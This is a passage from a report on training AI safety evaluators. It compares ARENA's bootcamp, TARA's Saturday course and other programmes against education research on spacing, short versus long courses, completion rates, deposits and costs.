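| 25–29 May (optional) | Basics of neural networks | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
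| 1–5 June | Building language models and studying their inner workings | 3.7 to 6.3 | 2.4 weeks |
| 8–12 June | Reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
| 15–19 June | Evaluations | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |
| 22–26 June | A research project of the participant's choice | – | – |

A typical day started with a lecture, followed by exercises in pairs. Around ten of the 26 participants criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, though about as many praised them. In the week on models' inner workings, some people got only about halfway through the material. Six participants thought the course was too short. They mainly wanted time to review the material and catch up, rather than more topics.

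The research on spacing supports their request. A participant whose final project was an evaluation returned to the subject after a weekend, but the others may not have practised it again before going home. Introducing a subject in the fourth week leaves no time for a gap of three to four weeks before the next practice, which suits people who won't use the skill in a job for a long time. ARENA could fix this with little effort by giving everyone a short evaluation to run in the first week of June and a harder one on the last day.

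### The week on evaluations

Participants left more confident about evaluations than about either of the other two advanced subjects. After one week of teaching, they placed themselves, on average, about 70% of the way from complete beginner to complete expert. Their confidence in designing an evaluation rose from 5.0 to 8.1, and in building an AI agent from 4.5 to 8.3.

Yet participants estimated that learning the week's material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, the shortest estimate for any subject, and only one of the 26 chose it as their favourite part. Participants often found the exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks and wanted quicker feedback on whether they were on the right track. There were also requests for more on baselines, statistical significance and what makes an evaluation strong.

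The most likely explanation is that the week taught the procedures of evaluation well and judgement less well. A good programmer can learn to connect to a model or run a test in Inspect without a teacher, because the program either works or fails. But no error message appears when a test has no baseline or its tasks don't resemble the threat. To learn to spot these flaws, people need an instructor who knows the answer, which is the purpose of seeded cases. The estimate of 1.3 weeks may also be too low, because people who never found out what their evaluations lacked would underestimate how long it takes to learn.

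ARENA 9.0, which ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026, listed case studies of evaluations among its topics. These case studies could help if participants have to find the evaluations' flaws themselves. ARENA doesn't seem to have published results from that course yet.

### Four courses with similar ratings

Earlier courses produced much the same pattern:

| Course | Applications | Participants surveyed | Self-rated evaluation skill | Estimated time to learn evaluations alone |
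|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 1.3 weeks |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 1.5 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 1.6 weeks |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

(The report on ARENA 6.0 also gives the starting figure as 3.9.) The consistency suggests that the increase in confidence is real and that ARENA can reproduce it, but it doesn't show how much of the increase reflects skill. ARENA 8.0 was the most competitive round, but its participants gave themselves the lowest starting score. ARENA attributes this to the many PhD students from other fields, who were especially aware of what they didn't know. If so, the scores depend partly on how modest participants are.

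The ratings could also understate what people learned. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 said they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they hadn't yet discovered how much there was to know. ARENA therefore asked the next two groups how accurate their first ratings had been. In ARENA 7.0, about equal numbers thought they had been too high, too low and about right. In ARENA 8.0, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority too low, and two people too high. These answers are also self-assessments, so a three-hour performance test on the last day would be far more informative.

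### What graduates do next

ARENA says former participants have gone on to work at AISI, METR and Apollo Research, but it doesn't seem to have published a systematic follow-up. Its end-of-course job figures don't show much about the effect of the training. Six participants in ARENA 8.0 had confirmed full-time AI safety jobs, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were applying for specific jobs, and two of those applications resulted directly from being at ARENA. Those two applications are limited evidence of the value of contacts, but better evidence than the six confirmed jobs.

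*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses a 2025 survey of former fellows of MATS, a research fellowship. It covers 123 responses about jobs, funding and publications, and warns that people who were doing well were more likely to reply. A career survey can't show whether someone still remembers how to check a transcript, and the results wouldn't carry over to a bootcamp because MATS fellows spend their time on research with a mentor.

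ML4Good runs much shorter AI safety bootcamps, with about 20 people each. Its 2026 camps, in Europe, South Africa and Canada, lasted nine days, and ML4Good asked participants to prepare for 10 to 20 hours beforehand. Some camps covered governance and strategy instead of technical work, which could suit officials who need to read evaluations but not run them. For the later camps, ML4Good wanted people who had already taken a first step, such as an introductory course. The announcements include no results. A nine-day camp allows a gap of at most eight days between two sessions on the same material, which is about right for somebody who will use it a month later. If the preparation introduced the same material a few weeks earlier, the gap could be longer without lengthening the camp.

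### Two years of PhD students' writing

Biology departments in the United States often give new PhD students a short course in research skills. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) followed 294 students at 53 institutions through the first two years of their degrees to find out whether these courses help. Forty-eight had attended a bootcamp, typically lasting two days to two weeks, or a summer "bridge" programme of four to eight weeks. The other 246 had attended neither.

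The researchers assessed students' skills from their writing instead of relying on their opinions of the courses. Each student supplied a research proposal or report they had written alone before starting the PhD, and another at the end of each year. Two biologists separately scored every piece, without knowing who had written it, on skills such as designing an experiment, analysing data and recognising the limits of a study. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed students about their confidence, their supervisors and whether they felt part of the research community.

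Across 115 comparisons, students who had attended the courses did no better than those who hadn't. Two differences reached the usual 5% threshold in the main analysis, and four did in a second analysis that adjusted for more of the students' background. All of these differences favoured the students who hadn't attended, but none remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about six such differences in 115 comparisons. Students had most often attended courses on data analysis (26 of the 48), programming (23), experimental design (22) and academic writing (21).

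Feldon and colleagues suggest that students like bootcamps because they mistake intensity for effectiveness. They also cite a study by Budé and colleagues that comes unusually close to comparing two formats. First-year university students took a statistics course with the same content, materials and activities over either six months or eight weeks. The six-month group did better on tests during the course and straight afterwards.

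However, the PhD study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. With groups of 48 and 246 students, a single comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/48 + 1/246)). If the real benefit were 0.24 standard deviations, the size that spacing produced in mathematics courses, the chance would be only about a third. Correcting for 115 comparisons lowers both figures. Students also weren't randomly assigned, so departments might have sent those who needed the most help, although adjusting for previous research experience hardly changed the results.

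### The Carpentries' reply

The Carpentries, a volunteer organisation that teaches researchers programming and data skills in two-day workshops, thought the study asked the wrong question. In the organisation's reply, *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word (2017) accepts that people learn more when the same hours are spread over several weeks, and recommends doing so wherever possible. But Word argues that a short course is often the only option, because there are too few instructors or because learners can't commit to a long course. Both constraints also apply to training in AI evaluation.

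Word's first criticism is that the study lumped together courses with different aims. If one course taught writing and another taught statistics, averaging over both could hide the success of each. Only 26 of the 48 students had attended a course that covered data analysis, so a benefit of 0.5 standard deviations for those 26 would shrink to about 0.27 across all 48, too small for the study to detect reliably. The problem is worse for programming, because Feldon and colleagues' scoring guide for the written work doesn't include it.

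Word also points out that everyone in the study then received two years of PhD training. Students who missed the bootcamp could have learned the same things later, so the course may have given its participants a temporary head start. Feldon and colleagues describe something similar in eight Texas summer programmes for students about to start university. Those who attended were slightly more likely to pass mathematics and writing courses in their first semester, but the difference was no longer significant after two years.

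The Carpentries' own evidence is weaker than the evidence the organisation criticises. In a long-term survey of 530 former participants, 77% said they were more confident with the tools they learned, and more reported using them daily than before the workshop. Word reasonably argues that people can judge their own confidence and working habits better than their skill. But the survey had no comparison group, and researchers who sign up for a programming workshop would probably have programmed more in the following months anyway.

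The study still shows that, on average, adding a short course to a long training programme left no large advantage one or two years later. This is relevant to an institute that plans to send new staff on a bootcamp and then train them on the job, since colleagues who skipped the bootcamp may catch up. A recruit who spends six months waiting for a clearance is in a different position because they get no other training during that time. They also have less opportunity to practise the skill, and the study provides no evidence about how much of it they would retain.

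### Short courses against no course

Randomised trials can at least test whether people learn more from a technical bootcamp than from no bootcamp. Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak offered randomly selected applicants a place on an oversubscribed coding bootcamp for women in Buenos Aires and Bogotá, with a scholarship that covered most of the cost. Shortly after the course ended, the women offered places had better coding skills than the other applicants and were more likely to have found a job in technology. Because the offers were random, differences in talent or motivation can't easily explain the result. But the course was both intensive and part-time, so it doesn't fit neatly into a comparison of the two formats, and the follow-up came too soon to show whether the gains lasted.

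Surgical training has the same gap in its evidence. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that the courses help for up to six months but that their lasting effects are uncertain.

At meetings in December 2021 and May 2022, 30 training specialists from ten countries tried to agree on how to improve short courses. In *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training*, Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues (2023) took the PhD study seriously and accepted that short courses may be much less effective than people commonly realise, even though four of them had contributed to the Carpentries' reply. They also noted that instructors are usually subject experts who may never have learned to teach, and that many courses run once and disappear, so nobody can build on what worked.

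Williams and colleagues' 14 recommendations include training the instructors, testing what learners already know and sharing the infrastructure for assessment. The group also advises against relying on a short course alone when it doesn't suit the goal. Short courses suit small updates to existing skills, while people learning a complex set of skills or a new discipline may need longer. By that standard, a three-day course would suit an AI institute that wants to teach its staff new monitoring tools, but not one that wants to turn a policy official into an evaluator. The group adds that a short course should prepare people to go on learning by themselves, because it will rarely teach everything they need. The recommendations are the considered opinions of experienced people, many of whom run short courses, and the group didn't test whether following them improves learning.

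### Structure, help and lasting skill

The best-supported benefit of an intensive bootcamp is that participants do the work. One ARENA participant thought they could have learned the material almost as quickly alone, but valued the course because it "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another doubted they would have learned even a tenth of it alone. People can report fairly reliably on whether they would have kept going, and the attendance figures are consistent with these accounts. But ARENA chooses its participants carefully, so they might have been unusually persistent in any format.

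Quick access to help also has reasonable support, because it gives trainees the specific, immediate feedback that research on practice recommends. This is easier in a bootcamp, where instructors and trainees share a room all day, but participants' complaints about the evaluations week show that full-time teaching doesn't guarantee it. The evidence for the value of contacts is limited to a few job applications and participants' enthusiasm.

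No comparable evidence shows that bootcamps teach lasting evaluation skill. None of the bootcamps described here has reported a scored test of that skill after six months. Intensive courses can produce excellent results, as the Navy's 16-week Digital Tutor course did within about a month of graduation, but that course gave students individual tutoring and a large stock of realistic faults to practise on.

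ARENA could run one because it turns away so many people. It could pick 60 suitable applicants, draw lots for 30 places, and give all 60 the same performance test six months after the course. Two rounds would provide 60 people in each group, close to the 63 needed to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, though similarities within each class would raise the number needed. The organisers may not want to give up choosing the very best applicants. But they would learn whether 1.3 weeks was a good guess, and how their graduates compare with equally able people who had only ARENA's free online materials and whatever else they could find.

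## Part-time programmes

Many people who would make good evaluators can't take five weeks off for a bootcamp but could study in the evenings or at weekends. The best-documented part-time programme, in Australia, used ARENA's materials, but it differed from ARENA in too many other ways for their results to show which teaches better. University research offers somewhat fairer comparisons, and the few studies that tested students months later mostly found little difference between short and long courses.

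### Learning around a job

Trainees on a part-time programme keep their salaries and have several days between sessions to practise. Those whose jobs involve evaluations can also get spaced practice on real material at work, without taking up teaching time. For example, an official who learns on Saturday to ask about baselines can ask a company about them on Monday.

A long course can also fill the wait for a security clearance. If a recruit takes a five-week bootcamp at the start of a six-month wait, nearly five months pass between the last session and the first day at work. A weekly course that runs for most of the wait could cut that gap to a few weeks. A bootcamp at the end of the wait is hard to schedule because recruits rarely know when their clearance will arrive.

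The drawback of part-time programmes is that students have to balance the course with work and family for months. In the United States, part-time students complete their qualifications at roughly half the rate of full-time students, according to Ithaka S+R's *Part Time, Full Potential*. Competing obligations are one cause, but part-time students also tend to have less money, so the schedule doesn't explain the whole gap.

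Long courses are easy to put off. For *Fast Track to Success?*, Matheny, Dell and colleagues (2025) interviewed a community college student who was taking one short, intensive course alongside two 15-week ones. She prioritised the short course and put key assignments for the other two on "the back burner". A trainee with a deadline at work would probably put off work for a Saturday course in the same way.

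Trainees may also skip the practice between sessions. *Implementing Distributed Practice in Statistics Courses* reports two experiments in which students were given practice tasks to do either spread out or crammed together before a deadline. When the tasks were voluntary, only 41% of the students did them (29% crammed and 12% spread out). When the tasks were compulsory, 81% did them, and the students who spread them out did clearly better on tests of retention and transfer. A part-time timetable leaves room to spread practice out, but organisers may have to make the practice compulsory.

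### Fourteen Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran its first course in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. Its organisers wanted to reach engineers, researchers and students who couldn't leave a job, a degree or a family for a course overseas. They chose 21 people from 46 applicants, and 19 finished.

Participants met in their own city every Saturday from 9:30 to 17:00. After an hour's lecture, they worked through ARENA's exercises in pairs, with one teaching assistant helping both cities online. The first three weeks covered the basics of neural networks, and the next five the inner workings of language models. Participants then spent three Saturdays on evaluations and three on a project of their own.

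Each Saturday session covered about one day of ARENA's course, so the full course would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers dropped reinforcement learning to save time, and several participants said they missed it. But a participant who fell behind on Saturday had six days to catch up, which nobody has in a bootcamp.

Before the projects began, participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the sessions, though the amount varied between people and from week to week. Over 11 weeks that comes to about 38 hours, on top of about 83 hours of Saturday sessions including breaks, so they did nearly a third of their learning away from the group. The organisers think more structure and some shared working sessions during the week would help.

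Participants changed partners each week to meet more people and see different ways of working, but some felt that a mismatch in skill slowed them down. ARENA's organisers get feedback daily, so they have five chances a week to improve the pairings, whereas the organisers of a Saturday course have one.

The weekly meetings seem to have kept people going. On average, participants put their chances of finishing ARENA's materials alone at 42%, and nine of the 19 put them at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who finished the course, but they resemble what ARENA's participants said about structure and motivation. A part-time course can apparently provide both. Seven people thought 14 weeks was about right, seven found it a little too long and five a little too short.

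TARA's evidence of learning is as weak as ARENA's. Every week, the organisers asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the previous week's main ideas to a newcomer. Most were moderately to very confident, but nobody tested whether they could, either during the programme or at the end.

### Later rounds and other courses

TARA has grown quickly. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, reported that it had accepted about 75 people across six cities in Asia and the Pacific for the first round of 2026, with nine places left. TARA planned for each teaching assistant to support about 26 participants in two cities. It also listed reinforcement learning among the topics but kept the programme at 14 weeks, so other subjects may have got less time. Its technical manager, Zac Broeren, named 12 target cities for the second round, from Auckland to Delhi. TARA doesn't seem to have published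 a full report on either round.

The training organisation BlueDot Impact offers *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour online course that people can take over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, trainees spend two to three hours reading and writing, then two hours discussing the material on a video call with about eight others. The topics include evaluations and red-teaming. Because trainees read about evaluations and discuss them, the course should suit officials who need to understand other people's results, but it is unlikely to teach anyone to build a sandbox.

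People who want practical work can go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project*, which takes another 30 hours and includes weekly mentoring from an AI safety expert. Graduates of the first course get priority. Someone who waits a few weeks and then chooses an evaluation as their project will return to the material after a useful gap.

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) has no taught stage. It pairs participants with experienced mentors for three months of part-time, remote research, and it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. A participant whose project is an evaluation could practise most of the job with expert feedback, but only on one case.

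### TARA beside ARENA

TARA used ARENA's materials, so it is tempting to treat the two courses as a test of the formats. The table compares TARA's first course with ARENA's summer 2026 course:

| | ARENA, May–June 2026 | TARA, March–May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 weekdays, the first five optional | 14 Saturdays, plus about 3 hours 25 minutes of study a week before the projects |
| Evaluations | 5 days | 3 days |
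| Reinforcement learning | 5 days | None |
| Project | 5 days, plus a hackathon | 3 days |
| Selection | 571 applicants; coding test and interview | 46 applicants; written application only |
| Help | Teaching assistants in the room | One teaching assistant online |
| Finished | 26 of 27 | 19 of 21 |
| Evidence of learning | Self-ratings before and after the course | Weekly ratings of confidence |
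| Later careers | No systematic follow-up | 9 of 15 graduates tracked had a fellowship or AI safety job within a year |

The entrants to ARENA and TARA were very different. ARENA offered places to about 6% of its applicants after testing their programming, while TARA took 46% without testing or interviewing them. If ARENA's graduates turned out to be better evaluators, that might be because they were better programmers at the start. ARENA's participants also had more teaching and newer material.

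The two courses asked participants to rate different abilities. ARENA's participants rated their skill at evaluations from 1 to 10, while TARA's rated their ability to explain the past week's ideas. Neither course has reported results from a performance test.

TARA's career figures look good, but they depend on which graduates replied. If none of the four graduates missing from Broeren's figures found a fellowship or job, the success rate would fall from 60% to 47%. There was also no comparison group, and people who spend 14 Saturdays studying AI safety are probably already trying to move into the field.

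TARA's organisers say their format maintains "70%+ of the quality" of more intensive programmes, but they don't define quality or cite test results to support this estimate. The figure can't refer to the amount of material, because TARA had 11 days of teaching and ARENA had 20.

### The same university course in weeks or months

Universities often teach the same course at two speeds, which makes comparison easier. Short courses usually look good at first. Matheny and colleagues compared courses of six to eight weeks with courses of 14 to 16 weeks across more than three million enrolments at Tennessee's community colleges. When students had taken both, the researchers could compare the same student's results in each format. The shorter format raised the pass rate by 4.9 percentage points, from a base of 77%, and cut withdrawals by about half.

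Students said they could concentrate better with fewer subjects at once. Some teachers admitted marking short courses more gently. "Your B paper becomes your A paper," one said. This makes the higher grades weak evidence of learning. Both teachers and students worried that people would forget the material sooner, but the researchers didn't test that.

A Canadian study did. Faught, Law and Zahradnik (2016), in *How Much Do Students Remember Over Time?*, followed students who had taken one of two courses at Brock University in Ontario. The university taught introductory health sciences over either 24 weeks or two weeks of full days, and clinical epidemiology over either 12 weeks or one. Each course had the same instructors and content in both formats. Students then took online quizzes after three, six and 12 months. Fifteen of the 20 questions in each quiz were ones they had answered correctly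 in the final exam:

| Course | Students | Kept after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health sciences, 24 weeks | 187 | 62% | 47% | 39% |
| Health sciences, 2 weeks | 20 | 59% | 44% | 35% |
| Epidemiology, 12 weeks | 35 | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Epidemiology, 1 week | 28 | 55% | 38% | 29% |

Students forgot a lot in both formats, and the differences between the two could easily be due to chance. The researchers counted an answer as remembered only if the student had also got it right in every earlier quiz, so the table somewhat exaggerates the forgetting. On the other five questions, which changed each time, students from the intensive courses were about ten percentage points behind after three months and slightly ahead after 12 months.

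Faught and colleagues concluded that intensive teaching doesn't compromise retention, but their data can't rule out a moderate disadvantage. So few people took the intensive courses that a single quiz had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations in health sciences or 0.71 in epidemiology, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Students in the longer format did slightly better in all six comparisons in the table, which would fit a small real advantage. Students also chose their format, and only 45% of those in the two-week health sciences course were majoring in the subject, compared with 86% in the 24-week version.

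Other studies with delayed tests had similar results. In *The effect of scheduling format on long-term retention*, LaFountain (1995) studied counselling graduate students who took a course in research and statistics, which is close to part of an evaluator's training. The course's format made no difference to their scores on a test six months later. Faught and colleagues also describe a study by Seamon, in which students on a three-week psychology course did better at the end than students on a 15-week one. Three years later the two groups did equally well, but only 15 people took that test.

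The main exception is the statistics course studied by Budé and colleagues, where the six-month group did better than the eight-week group. It also did better on open-ended questions about statistical tests, which suggests better understanding as well as better memory. But the university had shortened the course as part of a curriculum change, so students weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, and they were tested too soon to measure long-term retention.

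These results may seem inconsistent with the large benefits of spacing in memory experiments. A likely explanation is that the longer calendar adds little spacing. A 24-week course can still teach most topics only once, and students in either format may do much of their revision just before the exam.

BlueDot could run a much better comparison, because it already teaches the same content for the same number of hours at two speeds. It could randomly assign applicants who are free to take either version, then test everyone six months after their last session. Allowing for some similarity in scores within discussion groups, BlueDot would need about 85 people in each format, or 11 groups of eight, to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in test scores. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so it should be able to recruit enough. The test would measure how well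 people remember and understand ideas about evaluation, but not whether they could run an evaluation.

### Timetables that bring material back

TARA ran for nearly three times as many weeks as ARENA but covered most topics only once. Some participants returned to evaluations in their projects, writing tests for the collection that accompanies Inspect. Others chose projects on the inner workings of models and may not have run another evaluation before the course ended.

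Both courses could bring evaluations back without giving the subject any more days during the course:

| Course | Evaluation days as taught | Revised evaluation days |
|---|---|---|
| TARA | Saturdays 9, 10 and 11 | Saturdays 4, 8 and 11 |
| ARENA | 15–19 June | 5 June, 12 June and 17–19 June, with an optional online review on 17 July |

In the revised TARA, the five Saturdays on models' inner workings would go between the evaluation days. The order can change because trainees can test a model through its developer's interface without understanding its inner workings. On Saturday 4, trainees could run a small evaluation from start to finish. On Saturday 8, they would set up another from memory, then add an agent and decide what it may access. On Saturday 11, they would run a third and look for planted faults in the transcripts.

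If ARENA held two of its evaluation days earlier, one day on models' inner workings would move to 15 June and one on reinforcement learning to 16 June. Participants would then return to those subjects too, after 11 days and five days respectively. The online review would come four weeks after the last evaluation day.

The revised timetables have drawbacks. Participants would have to leave a subject half-finished and return to it later, and some at ARENA already found the pace too fast. They would probably also feel less fluent on Saturday 8 than if they had practised the week before, so they might rate the course lower. Nobody seems to have tested such a timetable on evaluators, but there is good evidence from a similar change in a mathematics course. The Learning Scientists' *Spaced Retrieval Practice Benefits Long-Term Learning and Transfer* describes a study by Hopkins and colleagues in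 which engineering students did spaced recall exercises throughout a precalculus course. They did better in that course and in the final exam of the next semester's calculus course.

Spreading out the evaluation days would also help trainees with demanding jobs. TARA required people to attend ten of the 14 Saturdays, so someone with a busy three weeks at work could have missed every session on evaluations and still finished. With the revised dates, they would miss one evaluation session in those three weeks, or at most two if they missed all four Saturdays from 8 to 11.

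Part-time programmes can fit in more repetition midweek. A 20-minute case on a topic from about a month earlier, due every Wednesday, would take about a tenth of the time TARA's participants already spent studying between sessions. Organisers should require participants to do these cases to finish the programme, since so few statistics students spaced out their practice when it was optional. Time for repetition on Saturdays could come from cutting ARENA's least useful programming problems, which TARA's organisers already want to remove.

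## Who finishes, who stays and what it costs

A training programme gives a government more evaluators only if people finish it, get a job in evaluation and stay there. Organisers mostly publish the completion rate, which is easy to misread because it depends on whom they count as having started.

### What a completion rate counts

Sharma, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Participation to Later Completion*, followed 876 people who joined a remote software internship in India. It offered self-paced courses in AI and web development, and 230 people completed at least one:

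| Who counts as having started | People | Completed a course |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who joined | 876 | 26% |
| People who took part in live sessions in the first week | 438 | 48% |
| People who enrolled in a course | 416 | 55% |

An organiser could honestly report any of these figures. A government that pays for every place should ask for the first one, which includes the people who never turned up.

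Organisers also define finishing differently, and none of the definitions here requires people to show that they can do anything new. In winter 2023, 63 people attended at least one session of AIS Collab Germany, a volunteer-run, mostly online introduction to AI safety, and the organisers counted 30 of them (48%) as having completed it. Fewer than five people submitted a project. If the course had required one, as TARA does, its completion rate would have been under 7%. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* calls participants "highly engaged" if they missed at most one session.

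### Open online courses

The lowest completion rates come from massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join, usually for free. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed 12.67 million registrations for Harvard and MIT courses between 2012 and 2018. About half of registrants never opened the course. In the last year of the data, 3% of those who did open it got a passing grade. The rate was 15% among those who had said they intended to finish and 46% among those who had paid for a certificate. Completion hadn't improved over the period, despite years of investment.

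People in all three groups could watch the same lectures, but those who had paid were about 15 times as likely to pass as participants overall. Who enrols can therefore affect pass rates more than the course format does.

Researchers have tried to raise completion with short exercises at the start of a course. Yeomans and Reich (2017) found that students in three Harvard courses were more likely to finish if they wrote down a study plan. Early work rose by as much as 29% among committed students fluent in English, according to Harvard Gazette's *Another disappointment for MOOCs* (2020).

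Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, then tested five such exercises on about a quarter of a million students in 247 courses. In one, students chose somebody to hold them to account, and in another they wrote about how finishing the course fitted their values. None of the five raised completion overall. The planning exercises made students more active for only the first few weeks. Writing about values helped students from developing countries, but only in courses where they had been finishing much less often than other students.

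The plans may often have been too vague. Cho, Tao and colleagues (2024) found in *Which planning tactics predict online course completion?* that learners whose plans named a time of day were more likely to finish, but only a quarter of learners made such plans. More organised people may be more likely both to name a time and to finish, so this doesn't show that naming a time helps. A planning exercise costs almost nothing to add to an evaluation course, but organisers shouldn't rely on it to keep people until the last week.

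### Small groups with fixed meetings

ARENA kept 26 of its 27 participants and TARA kept 19 of 21. Both meet in person at fixed times. AIS Collab Germany also has fixed weekly meetings and takes only two to three hours a week, but it lost many more people. In winter 2023, 55 of its 118 applicants never came, and attendance among the rest fell from about 90% to about 40% by the eighth week. In summer 2024, attendance fell from 78% to 38% before recovering to 48%. Of the 60 people who came at least once that summer, 38 completed the course.

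One likely reason is selection. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of its 83 applicants that summer, while ARENA offers places to about 6%. People who have passed its coding test and interview and arranged five weeks away from home would probably finish most courses. The research fellowship MATS is similarly selective, with about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026).

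In the Indian internship, completion rates varied widely with how active people were in the first week. Sharma and colleagues divided those who took part that week into three equal groups by activity. In the least active group, 6% completed a course, compared with 52% in the middle group and 85% in the most active. Of the 438 people who did nothing in the first week, only 21 completed one. Organisers could phone absentees after a week instead of waiting for them to drop out formally, though nobody knows how many would come back.

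Online courses can keep all their participants. In *Teaching home-visitors to support responsive caregiving*, a trial in Brazil, everyone assigned to an online course with live sessions completed it, and attendance at those sessions averaged 88%. The participants were learning to do their existing jobs better, so they had a clear reason to attend.

The best evidence on the effect of format alone is still the study of Tennessee's community colleges, where the same students withdrew from short courses about half as often as from long ones. That gives bootcamps some advantage in completion, but the advantage is probably much smaller than the gap in completion rates between ARENA and an online course that accepts nearly everyone.

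### Deadlines, company, pay and deposits

People work more steadily with deadlines, and seem to do best when somebody else sets them. *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?* (Patterson, 2015) describes an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch in which students proofread several papers over three weeks. Those given evenly spaced deadlines by the researchers did best, followed by those who could set their own binding deadlines, then those with a single deadline at the end.

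Patterson's trial randomly assigned 657 students in an online statistics course to one of three software tools or a control group. A tool that let students set a daily limit on distracting websites in advance raised completion by 11 percentage points. Reminders about time spent on those websites had no measurable effect. Only 18% of the course's participants joined the trial, so those who did may have been unusually keen to change their habits.

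A fixed appointment may also help if people can't easily ignore it. Meenakshi, Ayinampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity*, describe an online course that people could enter only during a two-hour slot they had booked. Participants turned up for 87% of the slots and were active for at least half the time in 55%, but a little over a minute of activity counted as turning up. Among 180 people who had started the course before the scheme began, study rose from 1.01 to 1.33 days a week. They had chosen to continue under the new rules, however, and there was no randomised control group. In an earlier trial with 18,043 learners, which the paper cites, simply inviting people to schedule their study time made no difference to how long they kept going.

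The evidence on social support is less direct. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude from research on colleges that advisers, tutors and peer groups are the most important support for students. But a friendly group isn't always enough to keep people attending. Most of AIS Collab Germany's 63 winter participants had stopped attending by the last week, even though those who answered a survey rated the sense of community at 8.9 out of 10. Only about 18 answered, and they were probably the ones who had stayed.

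Paid study time makes it easier to fit in a course, particularly for officials with children or a second job. None of these trials measured its effect on completion. A government could easily test that effect by giving some officials a paid day each week for the course and asking others to study in their own time.

#### Does money at stake help?

TARA took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and paid back 165 dollars to those who met its attendance rule and completed a project. Most people finished, but TARA had no comparison group, so they might have finished without the deposit. The deposit could also have discouraged people who doubted they would finish from joining, which would raise the completion rate without helping anyone persist.

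Studies of course fees give mixed results. *Studying Learner Behavior in Online Courses With Free-Certificate Coupons* (Littenberg-Tobias, Ruiperez Valiente and Reich, 2020) compared people who paid for certificates with people who could get them free. On courses for teachers, 47% of those with free certificates finished, compared with 41% of those who paid $49. On an expensive quantum computing programme, 50% of people with free places finished, compared with 77% of those who paid. Neither comparison was randomised. The same paper cites a trial by Ketel and colleagues that randomly varied the price of a tutorial at a Dutch university and found no effect on attendance or grades.

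A refundable deposit might work better than a fee because trainees can get it back by finishing. But few people choose to put their own money at risk. In *Study More Tomorrow* (2022), only 10% of college students accepted a contract that would fine them for missing tutoring after a poor mid-term grade. A review cited in *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) found that an average of 22% of people accepted such penalties across 14 studies. Most trainees would therefore turn down an optional deposit, and a compulsory one might put off those with little money.

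TARA could test whether its deposit raises completion by accepting people first and then asking a randomly chosen half to pay it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%, it would need about 200 people in each group. That is more than five rounds of the size it ran in early 2026.

### What a place costs

TARA's first course cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or 899 (about £430 at the time) for each participant and 994 for each person who finished. TARA paid its teaching assistant, but volunteers did much of the organising and the rooms were free.

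Volunteer time can be a large part of the true cost. AIS Collab Germany estimates that its volunteers spend nine to ten hours for each successful participant. AI Safety Camp, an online research programme for small teams, has budgeted $7,000 a month for each organiser. At that rate, the German volunteers' time would cost about $400 per successful participant. AI Safety Camp's budget was $313,000 for an expected 165 people, or about $1,900 each, with more than half going to participants' stipends.

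Bootcamps usually cost more because they provide food and accommodation. ML4Good spends about €30,000 on a camp of about 20 people, or €1,500 each for little more than a week. ARENA doesn't seem to have published a cost per participant, but its grants allow a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895 in July 2024, or about £8,200 per participant if it paid for one course of 30 people. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records another of £845,790 in January 2025. That is about £15,400 per participant if it paid for ARENA's two courses in 2025, or about £10,100 if it also paid for the course in January 2026. The grants may have covered other work, and ARENA may have had other income.

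These figures exclude the trainees' wages. For an official earning £52,000 a year, or £1,000 a week, 25 working days of training cost £5,000 in wages, whether taken all at once or one day a week. If trainees study on Saturdays or take unpaid leave, they bear that cost themselves, and some capable people can't afford to.

### Finding a job and staying in it

Some programmes report that many graduates find relevant work. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of fellows who stayed for the extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. They were a highly selected group, and many were probably not working for governments.

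*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including ARENA, MATS and BlueDot Impact, and found that none had published a comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who were just accepted with those who just missed out, 18 months after the decision. Organisers already have the application scores, and they could find many of the outcomes on public career profiles. Most courses are too small to do this alone, so they would have to combine their data.

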